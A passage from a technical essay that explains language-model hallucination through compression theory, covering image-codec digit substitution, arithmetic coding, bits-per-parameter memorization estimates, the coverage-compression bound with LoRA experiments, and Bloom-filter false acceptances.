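A compressor can make errors when it has too few bits and doesn't store the residual, which is the difference between the original and the reconstruction. The distortion measure affects which details are wrong, and the limits on the decoder's output determine whether the errors are noticeable. Whether language models meet these conditions depends on what their weights store.

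The size of a whole file is a poor guide to whether a small detail got enough bits. The photograph in which HiFiC changed two digits took up 159 KB, or nearly 1.3 million bits, while eight random digits take only 27 bits to store exactly. The file was large enough to hold the number, but the encoder used too few bits on that small patch. This also helps explain why tripling the average rate made miscompressions rarer without eliminating them, since a small detail can still get too few bits when the average is much higher.

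**Valid or realistic output.** The digit experiment is the best-controlled test because Blau and Michaeli kept the pictures and the rate the same and changed only the weight on realism. That change alone turned blurred shapes into sharp but wrong digits. The contrast between HiFiC and CDC is weaker evidence for the same effect, since the two codecs differ in design and training data, and both aim at realism.

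A decoder doesn't need training in realism if every output it can produce is valid, as with JBIG2. Errors from averaging are visible only when the average of valid outputs is not itself valid. Averaging a picture of a 6 with a picture of an 8 gives a smudge, but averaging the numbers 6 and 8 gives 7, which looks as good as either.

**Squared error does not measure meaning.** A dozen or so pixels distinguish a small 6 from an 8. That is about three in a million on an A4 page scanned at 200 dpi, so swapping the digits barely changes the squared error. *End-to-End Semantic Preservation in Text-Aware Image Compression Systems* (2025) describes a codec trained with an added penalty when text recognition software misreads its output, and compares it with the same codec trained without the penalty. In one example, both versions compressed a picture to just over 1,000 bits. The software read 3% of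 the text correctly without the penalty and 100% with it.

The software had scored only 48% on the original picture, so the new codec had evidently redrawn the letters in a form the software could read more easily. The ordinary codec, however, preserved more of the rest of the scene. Its score of 3% doesn't mean that it substituted clear but wrong letters, because illegible letters score just as badly. A measure that ignores meaning makes the text likely to be lost, but the decoder determines what replaces it.

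Average accuracy can't distinguish substitution from blurring either. In *CHEM*, Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025) measured how much detail networks invent when they sharpen telescope images or enlarge photographs. For each feature of an image, they calculated a range that should contain the true value, then measured how far the true value fell outside it. Networks with similar accuracy invented different amounts of detail.

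*PICD* (2025) describes a diffusion codec for screenshots and similar images that stores the text exactly, alongside the compressed picture. The decoder can then invent background detail without having to infer the words. The stored text does the same job as a residual for the part of the image where an error would matter most, though it is not strictly one. This works only if the encoder identifies the text correctly, since a 6 misread as an 8 will be stored as an 8.

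### A mark for what is missing

Hofer and Böhme (2026) argue that better codecs will still have to synthesize whatever information the file doesn't contain. That is true only if the decoder must fill every gap. It could instead mark a gap with an *erasure symbol*, which means "unreadable" and can't be mistaken for data, like the question marks in the list of digits.

An erasure, such as a question mark in place of an uncertain digit, shows the loss at least as clearly as a blur and can't mislead the reader as a substitution can. But a plain question mark omits clues that a blur may preserve, while a more detailed mark, such as "6 or 8", would keep them.

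A system will use erasures only if its distortion measure penalizes them less than guesses on average. Suppose a wrong digit adds 1 to the distortion and an erasure adds c. With no information about one of ten equally likely digits, a guess adds 0.9 on average, so an erasure is better if c is below 0.9. If the code has narrowed the digit down to an equally likely 6 or 8, a guess adds 0.5 on average, so c must be below 0.5. With c at 1, as in the earlier comparison with question marks, guessing is always better.

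A realism requirement penalizes a decoder for marking entries as missing, and it can rule out erasures even when c is low, because the originals contain none. In their example with 0s and 1s, Blau and Michaeli measured realism by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If a decoder erases 52% of entries, its output distribution is at least 0.52 away from the source on this measure. A limit of P = 0.05 would allow it to erase at most 5% of entries, and perfect realism would allow no erasures.

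Hofer and Böhme propose some partial substitutes for erasures. Viewers could see a label on every image that has passed through a neural codec, or could request the version the sender saw. They could also choose between a realistic picture and a blurrier one that is closer to the original. A decoder by Agustsson and colleagues can already produce both from a single file. But a label on the whole image doesn't show which detail is wrong, and current methods can't reliably find it afterwards. The encoder is better placed to find it because it still has the original. In their 2024 paper, Hofer and Böhme suggest the encoder could check its own reconstruction, for example with text recognition, and use more bits wherever the meaning has changed. If it had no bits to spare, it could use the same check to decide where to put an erasure.

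## In what sense a language model compresses its training data

A scanner or image codec tends to replace a detail with a plausible but wrong one when it spends too few bits on that detail, always produces something valid or realistic, and keeps no record of how its output differs from the original. Whether language models do the same depends on what "compression" means, and researchers use the word in two ways. In the first sense, a program uses a model's predictions to compress text without losing a character. In the second, the model's weights hold a partial record of the training text. Only the second could explain why a model gives a false date of birth.

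### Compressing text without loss

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, combined large language models with *arithmetic coding*, an old method that turns a passage into a single number between 0 and 1. Suppose the passage is "Turn left now", with one token per word:

1. The encoder divides the range from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens, and each gets a slice as wide as its probability. If the model gives "Turn" a probability of 1/8, its slice might run from 0.5 to 0.625.
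2. The encoder divides that slice among the possible second tokens. After "Turn", the word "left" has a probability of 1/2 and gets the upper half, from 0.5625 to 0.625.
3. It divides the new slice in the same way. After "Turn left", the word "now" has a probability of 3/4 and gets the part from 0.5625 to 0.609375.
4. It stores just enough binary digits to identify that last slice. Five are enough here, 10010, because every binary fraction that starts with 0.10010 falls inside it.

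The decoder runs the same model. It finds that the number lies in the slice for "Turn", outputs that word, calculates the next set of slices and repeats the process until it has recovered all three tokens exactly.

The length of the code is almost exactly −log₂ P bits, where P is the probability the model gives the whole passage. For "Turn left now", P is 1/8 × 1/2 × 3/4, which comes to 4.4 bits. If the last word had had a probability of 1/100 instead of 3/4, the code would have been 10.6 bits long. A bad prediction therefore makes the file longer, but it can't put a wrong word into the text. The code serves as a residual, recording how the real text differs from what the model predicted.

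Pretraining raises the probability of the tokens that actually came next, so it also shortens this code. Delétang and colleagues conclude that standard language model training is training for maximum compression. In their tests, Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, while the common program gzip reduced it to 32.3%. However, decoding the result requires the model, and Chinchilla takes up about 140 gigabytes. A model with 3.2 million weights, trained on the first tenth of the same gigabyte, reached 17.7% with its size included.

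Good lossless compression doesn't require memory of the text being compressed. Chinchilla was trained mostly on text, yet it compressed speech recordings better than FLAC, a format designed for audio, because it could pick up patterns from the earlier part of each recording.

If the arithmetic decoder received random bits instead of a stored code, it would produce each passage with the probability the model assigns to it, which is the same as sampling from the model. A chatbot answering a question is in effect the lossless system's decoder without the compressed file that kept it accurate, so it has only the weights to draw on.

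### How much the weights can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts fit into a model's weights. They invented people and gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, chosen at random from lists. Based on the lengths of these lists, one person's details contain about 48 bits. They trained models of many sizes from scratch on sentences about these people, tested how accurately the models had learned the details, and calculated the smallest number of bits that could account for that accuracy. This came to about 2 bits per parameter (weight). The models had learned the facts independently of any particular wording and could answer questions about them.

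The figure of 2 bits assumes that each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, it fell to 1 bit. When seven out of eight tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. With a special marker at the start of every useful passage, they stored half as much. A model's *memory budget* for a set of facts, the number of bits it uses to store them, can therefore be far below its total capacity.

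Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences instead of facts, so that there was nothing to learn except the sequences themselves. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits. They used lossless code length to measure how much a model had memorized. If a trained model shortens the code for a sequence from 704 bits to 304, its weights must hold 400 bits of information about it. They trained models on more and more sequences until the total information stored levelled off, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added bits did not store more of the training data.

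These numbers come from particular training setups, and better training might store more. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to another family of very small models and got only about 0.8 bits per parameter. A range of roughly 1 to 4 bits is still precise enough to compare with the size of the training data.

Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits each, the parameters can hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. At Chinchilla's compression rate for Wikipedia, a token of four characters takes between 2 and 3 bits, so the compressed training text would need more than a thousand times the space available in the weights. Even a model with a trillion parameters could hold less than a tenth of the compressed text.

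Some researchers use "lossy compression" for a related process inside the model. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) examined the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a passage. Early in pretraining, these numbers came to carry more information about the text to be predicted. Later, they lost information about the input that did not help predict what followed. This supports the idea that training teaches a model what to discard. But the study measured what a model retains of the passage it is reading, which reveals little about how many facts its weights can reproduce afterwards.

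### What survives word for word

One bit per 520 tokens is an average, and the distribution is extremely uneven. Researchers usually test for *verbatim memorisation* by giving a model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checking whether it continues with exactly the next 50. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) ran a similar test on three models whose training data is public, and between 1% and just over 2% of the continuations matched. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models have memorised from 0.1% to 10% of their training sequences, and warns that each estimate depends on the model, the data and the procedure.

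Some books are memorised far more completely than average. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost completely, and reproduced nearly all of the Harry Potter book from its first few words. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) also obtained large parts of some books from commercial chatbots, though most attempts yielded little.

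Repetition explains much of this unevenness. According to *FictionalQA* (2025), the best-supported result in this field is that models memorise text more often when it occurs more often in the training data, and larger models need fewer repetitions. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that TildeOpen, a model for European languages, rarely reproduced the 965 training documents it was tested on. One exception was an Estonian medical text, which the model partly reproduced. The text and translations of it had occurred several times in the training data.

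Repetition doesn't guarantee memorisation, though. The Apertus developers skipped selected tokens when scoring the models' predictions during training. *Apertus* (2025) reports no verbatim memorisation, even of passages the models had seen 128 times.

An exact match isn't always evidence of memorisation either. Anyone who knows how software licences are written can finish a standard sentence from one without having read that licence. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) discusses cases in which models exactly completed passages that had never appeared word for word in their training data. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on a large enough dataset without duplicates completed training passages about as often as unseen ones. For this reason, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) counts a match as memorisation only if the model gives the passage a higher probability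 than it gives comparable text from outside the training data.

A model is unlikely to reproduce a novel through general skill at predicting text. Even if it gave every correct token a probability of 90%, it would get 50 tokens in a row right only about once in 200 attempts. Reproducing a whole book requires storing a great deal of information about that book, which uses capacity that is then unavailable for anything else.

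### Blurry JPEG, frozen concentrate or simulator

Chiang's essay is about compression in the weights, not arithmetic coding. Chiang asks the reader to imagine losing the internet forever and trying to save all the web's text on a private server with only 1% of the space needed. A program makes the text fit by storing statistical regularities instead of the words, so the server can no longer look up exact quotations and answers questions with the gist. Chiang describes ChatGPT as very similar to this, a blurry JPEG of the web whose blur is hard to see because the approximation is grammatical text. He uses the Xerox fault as the precedent.

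Chiang considers it an acceptable kind of blur when a model restates information in other words, but not when it makes things up. In early 2023, he was unsure whether engineers could eliminate the fabrication while keeping the ability to reword.

Parts of Chiang's comparison no longer hold. He wrote that a user would never get an exact match from such a system, but Llama 3.1 can reproduce the text of a novel. He also likened text generation to *interpolation*, in which an image program fills in a lost pixel with the average of its neighbours. Averaging produces blur, so it can't be how a model produces a specific but wrong date.

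Chiang also suggested that the analogy would stop applying once models write text as good as the text they learned from. One sign of this would be that companies willingly train new models on generated text. Researchers already do this in some cases. For example, Allen-Zhu and Li had Llama 2 write some of their artificial biographies. But this test measures the general quality of the writing, so a model could produce excellent training text and still have lost most people's birthdays.

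The computer scientist Lance Fortnow replied to the essay a week later on the blog Computational Complexity, in *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023). A JPEG decoder tries to recreate one original picture, but Fortnow pointed out that ChatGPT doesn't need to recreate any particular Wikipedia article, because many possible articles would explain the topic as well or better. He compared training, which removes the randomness from human writing, to removing water from orange juice to make concentrate. Generation then adds fresh randomness to get a new version.

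He also put this in mathematical terms. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints an article x. Instead of printing x directly, a program p can describe a set of m similar articles, and a further log₂ m bits then pick out x. For a good description,

|p| + log₂ m ≈ K(x),

where |p| is the length of p. An ideal chatbot would keep p and replace the other log₂ m bits with a random choice, just as the arithmetic decoder does when it runs on random bits.

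This describes style and wording better than the JPEG comparison does, but facts missing from p are still lost. If p contains a person's date of birth, every article in the set will have the right date. Otherwise the dates will vary, and a randomly chosen article will almost always have the wrong one. A reader of the blog defended Chiang on similar grounds, arguing that the "original picture" is the knowledge in the training data, not its exact characters.

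Other critics rejected the comparison with compression and called language models *simulators*. On this view, the prompt sets up a scene and the model continues it, and ChatGPT's helpful assistant is one of many characters that the model can play. This would explain why the same model may fail a problem as an assistant and solve it when a user asks it to answer as an algebra teacher. Both views can be right, because compression concerns how much information the weights hold, while simulation concerns how the model uses it. The simulator view may also explain why a model asked for a birthday gives a date even when its weights don't contain the right one, which compression doesn't explain. A well-informed character in a story would normally answer with a date, and the model continues the story.

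### Which facts get the bits

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, built a formal theory on the same mathematics that Fortnow used. They treat a trained model as the first part of a two-part code for its training data. The second part is the arithmetic code for whatever the model fails to predict. A small model shortens the total code most by learning grammar, which helps with every sentence. As the model gets larger, it has room for common facts and then for rarer ones. Facts that don't fit go into the second part, which a chatbot runs without.

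Common facts are stored first because storing them saves more bits. Storing a date shortens the code for the training text each time the date appears, so a date that appears 1,000 times saves far more than one that appears once. When the number of bits is limited, the best strategy is to use none of them on the rarest facts.

Pan and colleagues tested this on artificial biographies in which some people appeared far more often than others. Small models learned facts about only the frequent people, and larger models also learned about rarer ones. Each size of model failed to learn facts below a certain frequency, even though those facts might have appeared many times in its training data. When everyone appeared equally often, the prediction error hardly changed until the models reached a critical size, and then it dropped sharply. The theory describes an ideal model that uses its space perfectly,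 and it ignores the space taken up by grammar, so it predicts the order in which facts are lost better than the exact point at which a real model loses them.

A much broader claim comes from Yu, Zheng and Yu (2026), in *Do You Remember?*. They propose that all hallucination, in every kind of generative AI, is an artifact of decompression. They express this as

hallucination ∝ F × (1 − C),

where F is the number of valid outputs that fit the compressed record and C is the amount of information that the record retains about the original. When information is missing, they write, "the decompressor must guess".

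Yu and colleagues' experiments don't come close to establishing this. They stored pictures of faces in a small shared memory and redrew them with a diffusion decoder, but never counted false statements by a language model. They present the formula as a hypothesis. It predicts that models hallucinate more about rare things, which agrees with the results of Pan and colleagues. But models would also do this if the rare facts had never been in the training data. A decoder that lacks information doesn't have to guess, since it could print question marks. Forgetting is also a poor explanation for errors about text in the prompt.

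### From missing bits to false statements

A more careful version of the compression account limits itself to closed-book questions of fact. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The weights hold far fewer bits than the training text.
2. Training rewards a model for matching the distribution of that text.
3. The text that a model generates is nearly always well formed.
4. Facts missing from the weights therefore come out as plausible substitutions.

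A language model clearly has too few bits to store all its training text, but much of that text is repetition. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. If they are right, a model of that size has room for most of what people ask about. However, their estimate assumes ideal training, in which each fact appears about 1,000 times and the data contains no junk. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a less optimistic estimate by Lu and colleagues, that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database.

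Models also *generalise*, meaning they learn rules that work on cases they have never seen. Morris and colleagues point out that a model that can add can answer a sum it hasn't seen before. A model can therefore lose most of its training text without losing most of the answers. But generalising doesn't help with random facts such as phone numbers, so the first premise matters most for those that the training text mentions too rarely for the model to store.

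Fortnow's objection to the second premise is that if the goal is to match a distribution, any typical text will do, so there seems to be no original for the model to get wrong. That is true of generation, but pretraining scores every prediction against the actual next token. Suppose a biography gives a birthday and the weights contain nothing about the person. The best available prediction gives each day of the year a probability of about 1/365, for a loss of about 8.5 bits. Storing the date would remove nearly all of that loss each time the biography came up, so pretraining rewards the model for learning the correct date.

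The same arithmetic explains why a base model rarely says that a birthday is unknown. Biographies seldom say so, and if the model moved half of its probability from the dates to the word "unknown", encoding the correct date would take 9.5 bits instead of 8.5. Pretraining thus favours spreading probability evenly over actual dates, and sampling then produces one specific date. Post-training introduces other rewards and can change this behaviour, so the second premise describes a base model better than a finished chatbot.

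The third premise has good support. Grammar and spelling recur in every sentence, so by the reasoning of Pan and colleagues they should be the last things to degrade when a model is short of space. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that small models compressed to very few bits could still write rare words that they could no longer define. But a fluent answer doesn't have to be falsely precise, because a language model, unlike the scanner's decoder, can also produce a vague one such as "sometime in autumn".

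The conclusion that the model will guess is the weakest step in the argument. A model can also answer "I don't know", which need not take up much extra memory. If its probabilities are spread almost evenly over 365 days, the spread indicates that the date is missing. Even closely related models, such as Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, differ in how often they abstain. The three premises therefore explain why a model lacks a fact and why a guess will look convincing, but not why it guesses. To explain that, the account needs a fourth premise, that training hasn't taught the model to abstain when its probabilities are spread out.

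Even with that addition, a false date doesn't prove compression, since the true date may never have been in the training text. The error may also be a *recall failure*, where the model has stored the fact but gets it wrong in one context and right in another.

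## Wrong answers about facts the model has seen

A model can state a wrong birthday even though its training text gave the right one. Wang and colleagues proved how often a system with limited memory must make this kind of error. They also taught random facts to language models and found the pattern they expected. The proof is sound, but the experiments are weaker evidence than they look, because the models probably had room for far more facts than they learned.

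### The coverage-compression bound

The theory assumes N possible questions, each with one right answer out of K. The answers are random, so none of them gives a clue to any other. A learner sees the answers to M of the questions, stores what it can in B bits, and must then answer questions drawn at random from all N without looking anything up. Wang and colleagues proved that its error rate E satisfies

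E ≥ (M/N) · δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) · (1 − 1/K).

The part before the plus sign is *compression distortion*, the errors on questions the learner has seen. The function δ(B/M) is the lowest possible error rate with B/M bits per seen fact, found by solving the earlier R(D) formula for the error rate D. The part after the plus sign is *missing coverage*. The learner can only guess on an unseen question, and a guess is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K.

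The proof has four steps:

1. A memory of B bits has at most 2ᴮ different states, so it holds at most B bits of information about the seen answers.
2. The learner computes its replies from that memory. Computation can't add information about the true answers (the *data processing inequality*), so the replies also carry at most B bits about them.
3. Replies with an error rate of D must carry at least R(D) bits per fact. This is the *converse* of rate-distortion theory, the proof that no code can do better. R(D) therefore can't exceed B/M, and D can't be lower than δ(B/M).
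4. A random question is a seen one with probability M/N, which gives the weights of the two error rates in the bound.

160 bits can store about 48 facts without loss if each has ten possible answers, as in the earlier list of digits. The table shows the lowest possible error rates when there are 5,000 questions in all.

| Facts seen | Bits per seen fact | Error on seen facts | Error on all questions |
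|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.4 | 0% | 89.6% |
| 50 | 3.2 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| 100 | 1.6 | 27.5% | 88.8% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.032 | 83.1% | 83.1% |

With 50 facts, the memory is slightly too small, and the learner gets about one answer in 90 wrong. With 500 facts, it gets nearly two-thirds wrong, although it saw the right answer to each.

All of these wrong answers are valid digits from 0 to 9, because the theory allows the learner no other output. Like the JBIG2 decoder, it can't produce something illegible or leave a blank. The bound therefore explains how many seen facts the learner must get wrong, but it assumes that the errors will be plausible substitutions.

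### Storing selectively and storing structure

In the table, as the learner sees more facts, its error on those facts rises but its error on all questions falls.

Seeing more facts need not hurt a learner that can choose what to store, since it can ignore the extra ones. Wang and colleagues proved that its lowest possible overall error never rises as M grows. The simplest policy is to store 48 facts exactly and guess the rest, which gives about 93 right answers on 500 seen facts. An ideal code that spreads the same 160 bits over all 500 gets about 173 right. This code has the best average score but leaves every fact in doubt, so a user who needs to rely on particular answers might prefer the learner that stores 48 facts exactly.

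Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) showed in *Cram Less to Fit More* that language models recall fewer facts than they have room for when the training data contains more information than fits. The shortfall is worse when some facts appear much more often than others. To reduce it, they removed facts from the training data and evened out how often the rest appeared. On an annotated copy of Wikipedia, this let a model with 110 million parameters memorise 1.3 times as many facts, matching a model ten times its size trained on all the data.

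A model can also memorise odd passages when it lacks the capacity to store all its training data. Morris and colleagues trained a small model on more English text than it could hold, and the passages it memorised best were mostly those with rare words. It could reproduce one stray Japanese passage in full from a single token. An unusual passage takes many bits to encode, so memorising it makes the encoded training data much shorter, even if no one ever asks about it.

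Structure reduces the load because many questions can be answered from one stored fact. For example, someone's year of birth also gives the years they turned 18 and 21. In the version of the theory for such facts, each base fact determines the answers to c questions through known one-to-one rules, and M/N in the bound becomes cM/N. If 160 bits have to cover 250 base facts and each determines ten answers, the lowest overall error is 71.6%, compared with 88.2% for 250 unrelated facts. The error on the covered questions is 53.1% in both cases because the memory per base fact is the same. But with structure, the errors come in groups. If the stored year of birth is wrong, all the answers derived from it are also wrong, and they are consistent with one another.

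The theory leaves out the memory needed to store rules, so it underestimates how much memory structure requires. Rules save memory only if they can be used to answer enough questions to offset the memory they take up. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learner that has to fit both rules and facts into one limited store of information, and proves that the bits used for rules limit what remains for facts that no rule implies. In the paper's experiments, adding derived facts to the training data didn't necessarily help a model tell true base facts from false ones, and more complex rules could require a larger model.

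### Teaching random digits to language models

To test the theory, Wang and colleagues invented names, gave each a random digit and trained existing language models on sentences stating the pairs. Since the names were new, the researchers knew which facts each model had seen.

They trained the models with *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's own weights and adds a small set of trainable ones, called an adapter. The adapter's *rank* determines how many weights it has. They used ranks of 4, 16 and 64 as a stand-in for the memory budget, and trained on between 512 and 28,672 facts. The table gives the average error over three runs when Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, answered direct questions about names it had seen. Random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

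| Adapter rank | 512 facts | 2,048 facts | 8,192 facts | 28,672 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.2% | 11.8% | 70.4% | 88.4% |
| 16 | 3.2% | 4.7% | 38.2% | 86.2% |
| 64 | 2.1% | 3.0% | 10.5% | 71.2% |

Errors rise with the number of facts, and a higher rank delays the rise, as the theory predicts. Three larger models showed the same pattern at rank 16. With 8,192 facts, their error rates were 29.1% for Qwen3-32B, 33.4% for a Qwen model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and 43.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only part of its weights for each token.

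The researchers also asked the DeepSeek-trained model about unseen names, and it was wrong 89% to 90% of the time, almost exactly the error rate of random digits. They counted any reply without a valid digit as an error, so frequent replies of "unknown" would have pushed the rate above 90%. The model therefore almost always guessed, which is unsurprising because every example in its training had a digit as the answer.

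Paraphrased questions produced more errors than direct ones. With only 512 facts, the same model got 3.5% of direct questions wrong, but 15.2% of paraphrases and 19.4% of questions that expressed the relation between name and digit differently. So for more than one fact in ten, the model gave the right digit when asked directly but got the paraphrase wrong. The weights held those facts, so these errors are recall failures, and a shortage of bits for the digit can't be the whole explanation.

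A further test compared separate facts with structured ones, where each base fact determined the answers to ten questions. At 8,192 questions, structure reduced the error from 44.7% to 9.1%. At 28,672 questions, it reduced the error from 86.6% to 56.3%, a smaller benefit than the theory implies. Those 28,672 structured questions depended on only 2,868 base facts, so if only the number of independent facts mattered, their error should have been lower than the 44.7% for 8,192 separate facts. Learning the links between questions and base facts probably added to the error, as the analysis by Xu and colleagues would suggest.

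### Whether the adapters were full

The bound applies to a memory that has run out of bits, and these adapters probably hadn't. The largest set of facts, 28,672 random digits, contains about 95,000 bits, while even the rank-4 adapter adds about 3 million trainable weights to Qwen3-8B.

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how much adapters can store by training them on random tokens. On a very small model, adapters stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per trainable weight. Storage depended heavily on where the adapters were placed. A language model alternates between attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. On a model with half a billion parameters, adapters on the feed-forward layers stored about 2.3 bits per weight, while adapters of nearly the same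 size on the attention layers stored 0.53 at best, and nothing at a higher learning rate.

Wang and colleagues put their adapters only on attention layers. Still, at 0.53 bits per weight, the smallest adapter could hold about 1.6 million bits, 17 times what the largest set of facts required. The comparison is rough, because the models and tasks differed and Tan and colleagues trained for longer. But the gap is so large that limited capacity is unlikely to explain the errors.

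The results don't fit a fixed memory budget either. After correction for lucky guesses, Qwen3-8B at rank 16 recalled about 4,700 facts when trained on 8,192, but only about 1,200 when trained on 28,672. By the formula for R(D), its performance on the smaller set required at least 9,400 bits. An ideal learner with that much memory would have got 65% of the larger set wrong. The model got 86% wrong, so it had less usable memory when trained on more facts.

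Short training probably contributed. Qwen3-8B saw each fact only 20 times, in two sentences that it went through ten times. Tan and colleagues planted random eight-digit numbers (26.4 bits each) in the training data of an adapter with plenty of space. The adapter stored 4.5 bits of a number it had seen 3 times and 23.8 bits of one it had seen 48 times. However, Wang and colleagues kept the number of repetitions constant as they added facts, so too little repetition alone doesn't explain why a larger set was harder to learn.

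*Interference* might explain these errors. The weight changes that store one fact can disturb others, even if a better arrangement would have enough bits for all of them. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught two 8-billion-parameter models a fictional phone book and found that lower-rank adapters failed earlier as the book grew. They then compared one rank-32 adapter with eight rank-4 adapters that had the same total number of weights. Each small adapter learned an eighth of the phone book, and the researchers always selected the right one for each question. The small adapters stayed accurate on a phone book that was too large for the single adapter. They may have had more training per weight, and selecting the right one supplies some information, but the result suggests that the number of weights was not the limit.

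Interference can also damage older knowledge. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, trained Google's PaLM 2-S on questions whose answers it didn't know. They then tested it on other questions, including many it had reliably answered correctly before. When they stopped training early, it still got 95.6% of those right. When they continued until it had learned all the new answers, it got only 55.8% right. The old facts had been in the weights, and training on new ones either erased them or made them harder to retrieve.

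Rank is still a useful stand-in for relative memory, since Tan and colleagues found that total storage grew slightly faster than rank, roughly as rank to the power 1.13 between ranks 1 and 16. But we can't infer from rank how many bits an adapter used in a given experiment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim agreement only with the pattern their theory predicts. That pattern is real, but interference would produce it too. The experiments therefore show that a heavy load makes models get seen facts wrong, but not that a lack of bits is the reason.

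Models trained for much longer provide better evidence for a fixed budget. Once the total amount memorised by Morris and colleagues' models had levelled off, adding more items reduced the average amount stored per item, which matches the bound's assumption about how facts share memory.

### From random digits to ordinary facts

Random digits are a worst case, since most real facts have some connection to others. They also make substitution look inevitable, because a model that gets a digit wrong can only answer with another digit. Models have more freedom when answering ordinary questions, but their errors are often of the same kind. Before any extra training, Gekhman and colleagues asked PaLM 2-S where a place called Benedict was. The expected answer was Hubbard County, but the model's answers included Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas. When asked about the work of Scott McGrew, a journalist,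 it answered film director and actor, though sampling more answers also produced "journalist". The model had some record of the right profession, but often gave a different one.

*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that factual recall in 16 models rises along an S-shaped curve with model size and the amount of published research on the topic. Limited storage capacity would produce this pattern if models lost rarer facts first. But the study is correlational, and the number of publications is only a rough guide to what was in the training data. Determining whether a model stored a fact poorly or never saw it requires an experiment with known training data, like the one with random digits.

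The main form of the bound also requires an answer to every question. Wang and colleagues show in an appendix that allowing abstention changes the result completely. With 160 bits, a learner that answers only its 48 stored questions and declines the other 4,952 makes no errors. But it has to know which 48 it has stored. The theory provides that list without counting the memory needed to store it, which would be nearly 390 bits, more than twice the memory for the answers. A language model has no such list and has to rely on less certain signs, such as probabilities spread over many dates. According to *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026), when memory is too limited to separate facts from non-facts, the best strategy is to accept some false statements with high confidence.

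## False statements accepted as facts

The learner with 48 stored answers could recognise all 48 of their questions using a table of about 160 bits, less than half the size of an exact list, if the table also accepted one in ten of the other 4,952 questions by mistake. The learner would then also answer about 495 questions for which it has no stored answer, and it couldn't tell them from the 48.

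In computer science, *membership testing* is the task of deciding whether an item belongs to a stored set. Guo and Li treat hallucination as an error in this task. The stored set contains the true statements that a language model has learned, and a hallucination is a false statement that the model accepts as one of them. Their theory therefore covers statements that never appeared in the training data, unlike the bound on observed facts, which covers wrong answers about things the learner has seen.

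### A small table with false matches

The best-known membership tester is the *Bloom filter*, which dates from 1970. It consists of a row of bits, all 0 at first, and a few *hash functions*. A hash function is a fixed calculation that turns any text into a position in the row, scattered as if at random. The filter works like this:

1. To store a statement, the program computes one position with each hash function and sets the bits at those positions to 1.
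2. To check a statement, it computes the positions again and looks at the bits.
3. If any of them is 0, the program rejects the statement, because storing it would have set that bit to 1.
4. If all of them are 1, the program accepts the statement.

The filter accepts every stored statement. It sometimes also accepts a statement that was never stored, because other statements have set the same bits. The row of bits doesn't contain the statements themselves, so it can't be used to detect the mistake.

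For n statements, m bits and k hash functions, the rate of false acceptances is about (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k, a standard approximation that *ChainedFilter* (2023) includes in its review of such filters. With 10 bits per statement and seven hash functions, the rate is about 0.8%, whether the statements are phone numbers or whole biographies. If the program then stores twice as many statements in the same row of bits, the filter still accepts every stored statement, but the rate of false acceptances rises to about 14%.

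In 1978, Carter and colleagues proved that any table which recognises all its stored statements, and wrongly accepts a share ε of the others, needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits per stored statement. Dietzfelbinger and Pagh give a version of the proof in *Succinct Data Structures for Retrieval and Approximate Membership* (2008). A table with given contents accepts a fixed set of statements, roughly a share ε of all the possible ones. Those contents can represent any n facts that are all in the accepted set, but the probability that n randomly chosen facts are all in it is only about εⁿ. To cover every possible set of n facts, the table needs at least (1/ε)ⁿ different contents, which takes n log₂(1/ε) bits. An error rate of 1% therefore needs at least 6.6 bits per statement, and a Bloom filter uses about 9.6, or 44% more.

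### The cost of telling facts from non-facts

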